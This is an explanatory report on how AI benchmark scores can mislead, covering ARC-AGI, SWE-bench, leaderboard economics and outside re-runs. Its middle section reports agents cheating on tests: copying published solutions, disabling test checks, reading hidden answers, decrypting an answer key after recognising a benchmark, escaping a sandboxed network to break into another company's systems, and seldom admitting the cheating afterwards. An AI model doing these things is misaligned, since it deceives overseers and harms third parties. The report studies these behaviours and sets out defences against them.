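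Outside evaluators increasingly combine several tests, so that one bad benchmark affects the overall result less. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 70 and GPT-6 Astra at 67 on its coding index. The research group Epoch AI pools software benchmarks on a different scale, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 167 for Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra. In the companies' own DeepSWE figures, GPT-6 Astra had scored higher than Fable 5.1.

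When an index keeps replacing its parts, its scores are hard to compare over time. Claude Code with Fable 5 scored 77 on the Artificial Analysis coding index in June but about 67 in September, presumably because the index had become harder. A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's 67 with GPT-5.5's June score of 76 would think that OpenAI's coding agent had become worse.

By November, the organisation's general index had been renewed in similar ways. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) refers to the second version of a physics test and uses only a hard subset of it. Its robotics test was still a research preview, version 0.1, but the top model had already scored 79 and the staff were adding harder tasks.

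### ARC-AGI and its hidden puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling in enclosed shapes. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs language or specialist knowledge.

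The designers have kept the puzzles for official scoring secret from the beginning. ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grid format but has harder rules, has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles. The organisers use the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, so they have to send the puzzles to the companies that run those models. They use the fully private set to judge an annual contest. Contestants submit programs that run without internet access, so the puzzles stay under the organisers' control. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the semi-private set carries some risk of leaks.

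ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Scores on all three versions have risen a long way:

| Version | Launch | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 53.5% (2024 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24.03% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (best commercial model) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the harness (December 2026) |

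#### Limits on cost

A system that tries enough rules may find the right one, so the organisers also track the cost of each answer. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The winning team in 2025 spent 20 cents a puzzle. Commercial systems scored higher at the time but cost more. ARC Prize (2025) lists 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for an elaborate harness around Gemini 3 Pro at about $30 a puzzle.

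The cost of a given score has fallen quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% at $200 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro later got the same score for 49 cents a puzzle, a roughly 400-fold drop, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post. A cost limit can therefore make a test last longer, but not for long if costs keep falling this fast.

#### The organisers' account of overfitting

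Hiding the puzzles does not stop developers from practising on similar ones. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with the first two versions of the test, "accidentally or intentionally", but they could not determine which.

Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files represent each colour by a number. The organisers' prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct codes. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the puzzles are public and the organisers meant people to learn from them. The correct codes are little evidence of how much the material helped, which the organisers admit they cannot measure.

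The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could train on the test task at a much larger scale. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, software checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. With enough of them, nearly any hidden puzzle will resemble one the model has practised, because the hidden puzzles were designed in the same way as the public ones.

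One result from the 2026 contest suggests how far specialised preparation can raise the score of a model that is probably too small to be much use for anything else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%, though on the fully private puzzles.

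The best systems are less narrow. Four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in 2026, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It runs a general-purpose open-weight model, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips, and several agents write and test small programs for each puzzle. Most of this approach also works on ARC-AGI-3. The rise from 24% to 91% in about a year therefore seems to come from a mixture of better general models, clever engineering and practice with the format.

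#### A new format

For ARC-AGI-3, the designers replaced the puzzles with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to try actions, work out what they do and plan a way through at least six levels. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to make the games and tested them on people, who could solve all of them.

This time the designers tried to make the hidden games unlike the public ones, and they checked that the games were unlike each other. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones for the contest.

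The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person who is new to the game. Extra actions bring a quadratic penalty:

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Credit for the level |
|---|---|
| The same or fewer | 100% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Four times as many | About 6% |

When a system plays badly, small improvements barely raise its score, but a system that is nearly as efficient as people can gain 75 points by halving the number of actions it takes. The scoring rule could therefore explain part of the sudden rise in scores on this test. But the early models were slow and also failed to complete levels. By late July, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game.

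#### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% with the official harness.

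Some of that gain may not carry over to hidden games. Harness designers can look at the public games while they work, and Zeng and colleagues' procedure replayed any game that scored below 80 with another model or setting, then kept the better result. Still, these advantages alone seem unlikely to explain a rise from 13% to 95%. The model already had much of the ability, but the official harness had not brought it out.

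OpenAI made a similar complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). One setting let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other condensed long conversations to fit in the model's memory. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the organisers tested it both ways on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning, in a run that cost $19,000. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Both runs cost more than the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states for systems it displays.

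Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, the largest gap of the three models for which Faisal gives details. The test can no longer separate the leading models when they use adapters. It still can with the standard harness, although those scores partly reflect how well a model takes notes.

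Developers could have gamed this test too, by generating thousands of practice games or using the semi-private games, which had passed through their servers since March. The contest is better evidence of progress because its games were fully private and the programs ran offline. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Frieder, whose system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, reports that the system had no training on the test games and learned each game's rules by experimenting and keeping notes. Practice with similar games may still have helped some contestants, though leaked games are very unlikely to have helped.

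### Telling progress from gaming and flaws

A score can also rise because a designer repairs the test. If OpenAI had corrected the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged model that had failed them all might have gained more than 10 points. Correcting tests that were too lenient would have lowered scores.

Evaluators can separate the causes of a rise in scores by varying one thing at a time. If an unchanged model scores differently on a repaired test, the difference comes from the flaws in the original. A twin test like GSM1k and a change of format can then help estimate the gains from memory and practice. Any remaining gain is probably real progress, especially if people who use the model's work agree that it has improved. Nobody has made all these comparisons for SWE-bench or ARC-AGI, so there is no reliable way to tell how much each cause contributed to the rise in their scores.

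Gaming is sometimes an unlikely explanation for a high score. Suppose physicists write 50 research calculations with clear answers, show them to nobody, and run a new model on them once. The model gets 49 right.

The model could not have memorised those answers. Its developer might have trained it on other physics problems, but practice that enables a model to do new research calculations is real learning. After one run, the test would have almost no room for higher scores, even though nobody had cheated. With only 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 49 is about 89% to almost 100%, so the test could hardly show that a later model was better.

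The physicists' answer key might also contain mistakes. If they rechecked only the answers that disagreed with the key, they would never notice when the model and the key made the same mistake, so corrections could only raise the score. As tests get harder, people who can check the key may become difficult to find.

### How long a test lasts

Akhtar and colleagues counted how many benchmarks were saturated, but a count does not give a lifespan. The tests in this section provide a few rough ones:

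| Test | Launch | Sign that it was wearing out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | OpenAI's o3 did well in late 2024 | About 5 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Contest systems passed 85% by December 2026 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter in September 2026 | 5 months |

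SWE-Bench Pro belongs near the bottom of the table because its best score reached 80.3% after eight months. The signs are not equivalent. The table is also not a fair sample, because these tests are unusually famous. ARC-AGI-3 would look more durable if we counted only results from the standard harness.

Still, the three versions of ARC-AGI suggest that a better-designed test doesn't always last longer. ARC-AGI-3 had the most unusual format, the lowest starting score and the most deliberate protection against practice, but it lasted the shortest time. Models were improving faster by then, and more people were trying to beat the test. The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams. In 2026, 8,466 teams competed for prizes in two contests, and the largest AI companies were advertising their scores.

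Each time a test wears out, its designer has to build a new one. By December 2025, the ARC Prize team had spent six months working mainly on ARC-AGI-3, which was still more than three months from release. The team therefore spent longer building the test than GPT-6 Astra took to nearly complete it. The team plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.

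## Models that find the answer or fool the grader by themselves

A model that works as an agent, acting through tools such as a web browser or a command line, can also raise its own score during a test. It may find the answer online or get the grader to accept work that does not do the task. This can happen without anyone at the developer planning it or knowing about it.

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that some models had looked up published solutions to security puzzles and others had passed coding tasks by disabling checks in the tests. Researchers usually call both behaviors cheating, which describes what a model did without implying a motive.

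### How training rewards a shortcut

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a copied answer gets the same reward as one the model worked out itself.

Suppose honest attempts pass 30% of the time, attempts using a shortcut pass 90% of the time, and 5% of attempts use the shortcut at first. If each round of training favours each approach in proportion to how often it passed, the odds of using the shortcut triple every round. The shortcut's share of attempts rises from 5% to 14%, 32%, 59% and then 81% after four rounds.

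Developers have seen the same pressure in real training, though it is messier. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports an early training run in which 12.33% of all attempts in one coding environment, and 42.84% of those that earned a reward, exploited leaked solutions. Attempts that used a leak were therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't. The researchers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

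The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further precautions. The developers graded each solution in a separate environment so that changes the model made in its workspace could not carry over to the grader. A second model then inspected the solutions that passed, and any it judged to be cheating received no reward. Even developers who never intend their models to cheat choose how carefully to guard against cheating during training.

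### What 22 models did on 23 security puzzles

The most detailed study of the effect on scores is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode. It tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles from Cybench, a security benchmark. In each puzzle, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string of text, called a flag. The puzzles came from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and the models had a search tool and up to 30 minutes.

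Every model attempted every puzzle three times, once with no instruction about cheating, once with a request to solve the puzzle legitimately, and once with a warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. That made 1,518 runs. An AI reviewer read the record of each run, a program searched for signs of cheating that the AI reviewer had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers left out 23 runs in which one model had mostly stopped without trying.

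| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passed | Solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Request not to cheat | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Warning of automatic failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

With no instruction, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two of them without cheating. The researchers counted a pass as cheated if the model had searched for a solution, even if the search didn't help. But nobody had told the models not to search, so whether searching counts as cheating here depends on what one thinks the test is for.

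Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between passing and solving to cheating. That accurately describes the runs, but the scores exaggerated the models' ability by less than 15 points. When the researchers asked the models not to cheat, the pass rate hardly changed and the rate of clean passes rose by 10 points. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20 passes, all clean. Many models had evidently cheated to get answers they could have reached honestly.

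Even with the warning, eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and in seven runs the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Models searched the web for answers much less often, but seven that had not previously looked for answers inside the test system began to do so. In a shorter version of the study, Kouremetis wrote that instructions had made four models cheat more. According to the full paper, chance could explain those increases, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition and two runs could easily differ by four puzzles out of 23.

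### Other tests give other rates

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for five models on its own security tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates for 475 runs of each model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With that many runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

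These are rates of attempted cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes them as lower bounds because the AI monitor that read the records may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and its results show a much wider spread. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures cheating. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

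| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had come within two points of the top DeepSWE score at the September launches. Its result here is a good reason to want to see the run records, though it does not show that the model cheated on DeepSWE.

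Some of the behaviour that Gray Swan counts would not inflate a benchmark score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. That is bad behaviour in an assistant, but quite different from copying an answer.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Three models appear in both the Dreadnode and the AISI results:

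| Model | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, warning | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

When given no instruction, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat twice as often as GPT-5.5, but in AISI's test it tried slightly less often than GPT-5.5. AISI's tasks came with rules about what was allowed, which probably explains part of the difference. A model also needs an opportunity to cheat, and a puzzle with a published solution offers more opportunity than a new puzzle on a sealed computer.

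The reported rate of cheating depends just as much on what is counted. Of Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, 33.0% included an attempt to cheat and 15.4% passed with cheating, while 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. CAISI had earlier found successful cheating in only 0.3% of its Cybench records, but it had tested older models and counted only puzzles that a model had solved by finding the answer online.

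Cheating can also distort comparisons over time, because its rate varies between model versions. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, which their employer Scale AI created, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 2% for GPT-5.1, then 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Models mostly cheated by reading the real fix in the project's stored history, which helps explain how they had passed so many of the benchmark's broken tasks.

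Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the newest models have become more honest, because they had not given every model the same access to the network and the project history. Some of the later models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat.

### A model that recognised the test

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found some of its answers in material about the benchmark itself. Most came from ordinary leaks, such as papers that quoted the questions. According to a summary in PKM Wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, in two runs the model inferred that it might be taking a test, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key.

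Anthropic flagged 11 answers, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. But the designers had encrypted the answers so that web searches wouldn't reveal them, and that protection weakens once a model can recognise the benchmark and decrypt the file.

### What designers can do, and what it costs

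Reading the record of each run is the most direct way to find cheating, but it is slow. Dreadnode's runs averaged about 111 messages each, and its AI judge often missed brief signs of cheating in long records. Checking only the start and end of a run is not enough. *BenchShield* (2026) found that agents typically did legitimate work first and exploited a weakness partway through. Asking the model afterwards takes little effort but is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models called their attempted cheating wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews run records by hand for all its published capability tests and says that this delays its results.

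Once someone has read the records, reporting separate rates for passing and solving costs almost nothing. Neither rate is quite the model's underlying ability. If a model passes a share *P* of tasks and passes a share *C* with cheating, its clean rate is *P* − *C*. If it could have solved a fraction *q* of the cheated tasks honestly, its real rate is

*P* − *C* + *q*·*C*.

In Dreadnode's study, asking models not to cheat raised the clean rate by about as much as expected if *q* were 0.64. On BrowseComp, eight of Opus 4.6's 11 flagged answers survived, so *q* was about 0.73. Anthropic found that only five of 11 survived for another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

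When cheating is common, scores that count it as failure and scores that count it as success can be too far apart to be useful. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and The Decoder reports that METR did not consider any of its estimates reliable.

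Adding an instruction not to cheat takes even less effort, and Dreadnode's results suggest that every designer should include one, but the wording needs care. Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles cleanly after the polite request but only 14 after the threat. The difference may be chance, or the threat may have made the model too cautious. Instructions can also encourage cheating. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Designers who test teams of agents therefore need to prevent agents from seeing each other's cheats.

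Cutting network access prevents a model from looking up answers, but it can also change what the test measures. AISI allowed internet access in one security exercise because a capable human attacker would have it. Luo and colleagues blocked the network for a task that three models had passed by fetching a published description of a robot. The models then succeeded in only one of nine new attempts, three per model. The new score no longer rewarded looking up the description, but the task had become much harder, so nobody could compare the new score with the old one. A block may also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had escaped a restricted network and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers.

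#### Attacking the grader first

Designers can look for weaknesses in a benchmark before release by having an agent try to pass without doing the work. Luo and colleagues cite an audit in which this approach got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. They also describe a method in which one agent attacks the grader, a second repairs it and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. On KernelBench, a programming benchmark, the method cut the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero.

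A repaired task can still be open to cheating after the original cheat stops working. Luo and colleagues blocked access to the project's history on one SWE-Bench Pro task, and the recorded cheat failed when they repeated it. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They now run new agents on every repaired task and read the records of those runs too. So far they have done this for only three tasks, and a stronger model might find a route that these agents missed.

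*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, protects its grader by checking each solution with its own clean copy of the code, which the agent cannot alter. Only 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) included an attempt to cheat. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, but eight attempts that exploited the tasks themselves earned some credit. The designers still had to check every run, and they set those eight scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

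A designer can also plant shortcuts on purpose to measure a model's tendency to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts whose use software can detect without relying on human or AI judges. This method does not protect the score from shortcuts that nobody planted.

### Is the developer responsible?

A developer that publishes a score without checking whether its model cheated is at least responsible for the missing check, because it trained the model, often ran the test, usually has the fullest records and benefits from the score. If it knows that cheating raised the score and publishes it uncorrected, it is gaming the benchmark in the ordinary sense, even if the model found the shortcut by itself. But a developer does not choose each shortcut its model takes and cannot find every one, so it seems unfair to accuse it of cheating because a model copied an answer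 in one run out of a thousand.

Developers now have little excuse for not knowing about the problem. CAISI publicly recommended reviewing run records in 2025, and Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp results show that a developer can do this and publish a lower score. Practice varies even within one company. Of the developers that Kouremetis and colleagues studied, four evaluate security skills, including Anthropic, and none of their reports described checking those results for cheating. Anthropic did, however, exclude cheated runs from its coding scores for Opus 4.7. According to R&D World, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks", but readers can't tell from such a general admission how much to lower a particular score.

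Leaderboards that count every pass also penalise developers who make their models cheat less. Luo and colleagues selected 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Fable 5 had passed, so the newer Fable 5.1 could not have come out ahead on total passes. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of them, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 that Fable 5.1 failed. Fable 5.1 had 32 passes without cheating, compared with 13 for Fable 5.

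## Who writes, pays for and checks the test

The companies whose models are tested pay for some of the work of writing new questions, repairing graders and reading run records. They also write tests themselves and control how much access outsiders get to their models. These conflicts of interest make independent checks more valuable, though they don't in themselves make a score wrong.

### Arena's income

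Arena started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other companies detailed results on how its visitors judge their models. According to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, customers also receive samples of the feedback so they can check the results.

LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. The valuation was more than 50 times its annual sales rate of just over $30 million, presumably because investors expected developers to buy much more. One of those investors, Andreessen Horowitz, also has a stake in OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June.

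Arena's defence is that nobody can buy a rank. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, called the public leaderboard "a charity" and "a loss leader" in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026). Developers can't pay to add a released model or remove a bad score. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of its work. There is no public evidence that Arena has ever sold a place.

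Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Arena has one advantage over them, because visitors' votes determine its scores and no analyst can simply award a higher one. But its staff decide how often each model appears, which votes to filter out and how to adjust for style. Arena says its calculation corrects for uneven sampling.

The analyst firm Sacra reports that Arena's customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. This gives Arena a reason to keep letting developers privately test many variants, a practice Singh and colleagues wanted to limit. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of publicly available models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Developers also receive data from these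 tests, so they may be able to buy information that helps them earn a higher rank, even though they can't buy the rank itself.

Constantin's article notes that Arena's income depends on use and does not automatically recur, so a large developer that disliked a change to the leaderboard could quickly cut its spending. Arena's promise of neutrality is harder to keep when a few customers can do that.

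### What OpenAI paid for and could see

The maths benchmark FrontierMath is more closely tied to an AI developer. The research group Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write its problems and presented the benchmark in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the group had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50, which Epoch kept back. OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train on the material.

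Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI and Epoch had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, and Epoch disclosed the funding the same day. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems still did not know about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that, after criticism in January, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start.

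The score made the secrecy look worse. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying at the presentation that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 could solve more than 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its results accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for them until it had tested the model itself.

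OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. In Epoch's own results, published on 18 April, the model solved only about 10% of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the December model had used more computing power and that OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, and noted that its own run covered 290 problems while OpenAI's may have covered an earlier set of 180. Chance in the draw of problems is not enough to explain the gap of about 15 points, because the standard error of the difference is under 4 points for sets of those sizes. OpenAI later gave the released o3 a score of 15.8%, which suggests that much of the gap came from testing a different version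 with more computing power.

The low scores are also evidence against the most serious suspicion, that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath solutions. If o3 had memorized the solutions to 250 of the 300 problems, it would have scored at least 83%, so a result of 10% or 25% rules out anything close to that. OpenAI could still have gained a smaller advantage by using the problems to choose between versions of the model, or by finding similar problems to train it on. OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath to guide o3's development, but outsiders can't check this.

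Epoch could still test the released model and publish an unflattering result, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But the secrecy was a serious mistake. Readers in November 2024 could not have known that one of the companies competing on the benchmark owned it, and neither could some of the people who wrote it.

The holdout set helps, although it is small. If a model solves about half of the problems, its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The comparison would reveal whether a developer had trained extensively on the solutions, but probably not whether it had gained 5 points from them. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's results page that OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of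 it.

### Tests that developers write themselves

OpenAI has also written, promoted and retired a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted a possible strategic motive for retiring it, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. However, OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own GPT-5.2, and its criticisms of the tasks were specific enough for others to check. For a time, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor. Its designer, Scale AI, also had a conflict of interest, because it sells training data to AI developers and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

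Outsiders could examine those two benchmarks, but not the internal tests that now appear beside public ones in launch announcements. One is Expert-SWE, an undisclosed coding test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared this only with GPT-5.4's 68.5%, and Ganhotra points out that it gave no results for other companies' models.

Without the number of tasks, readers can't tell whether the newer model's 4.6-point lead is more than luck. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points, and the lead would mean very little. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the lead would be hard to dismiss.

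Other companies also publish results from their own tests. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 included results from an internal coding evaluation, which compared the model only with Anthropic's previous one. In May 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

Developers have good reasons to build internal tests, since rivals can't train on the tasks and a company can base them on work that its customers do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI responded to the problems with SWE-bench Verified partly by building tests that it would not publish. But then the developer that most wants a high score is the only one that knows what is in the test. It could let an outside evaluator inspect the tasks and run rival models on them under a confidentiality agreement, which would preserve most of the secrecy.

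### What an outside re-run can catch

To check a published score, an evaluator gets access to the model that customers can use, normally through the developer's paid service. It then chooses the harness, effort setting and number of attempts, runs every item and grades the answers. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets a model reason and run Python code, but requires it to submit its answer as a short Python function. Epoch publishes the full logs for the public problems, so readers can see what the model did.

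Artificial Analysis re-runs many tests in this way, and governments can do so too. In September 2025 CAISI, the US institute that had studied cheating by agents, compared models from DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. It ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers, so the questions never reached the company. But a government can also have an interest in the ranking. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which presented the results as proof of an American lead.

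A re-run sometimes confirms the developer's number. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 26.3% of FrontierMath's main set. Epoch got 24.8%, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points. Epoch's re-run of o3 on the same benchmark did not confirm OpenAI's number.

Re-running a test can expose an unusually generous harness, a lucky score picked from many runs, or a model that differs from the one on sale. It is nearly useless for detecting contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will also give them to an outside evaluator. It doesn't fix faulty tasks either.

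Outside evaluators also make mistakes. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two carefully maintained public leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench, using only the records they had published. A general-purpose agent appeared to trail a specialised one by 13 points on some airline customer-service tasks. It often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the leaderboard recorded about half of its runs as failures without grading them. When Liu graded those runs by the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed.

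Liu found three more kinds of error. One leaderboard had counted some costs twice, and some records attributed the grader's actions to the agent. A software check also misread four files when someone re-graded old runs, which lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks. Liu could find these problems without running any agents because the maintainers had published their records, whereas outsiders cannot check companies' internal tests this way.

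### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would publish the following information with it:

- how people reviewed the tasks, what they found and which tasks they removed;
- any requirement that the tests enforce but the task description leaves out, such as the name of a function;
- what the designer did to limit leaks, and the results of any checks for them;
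- how much uncertainty remains;
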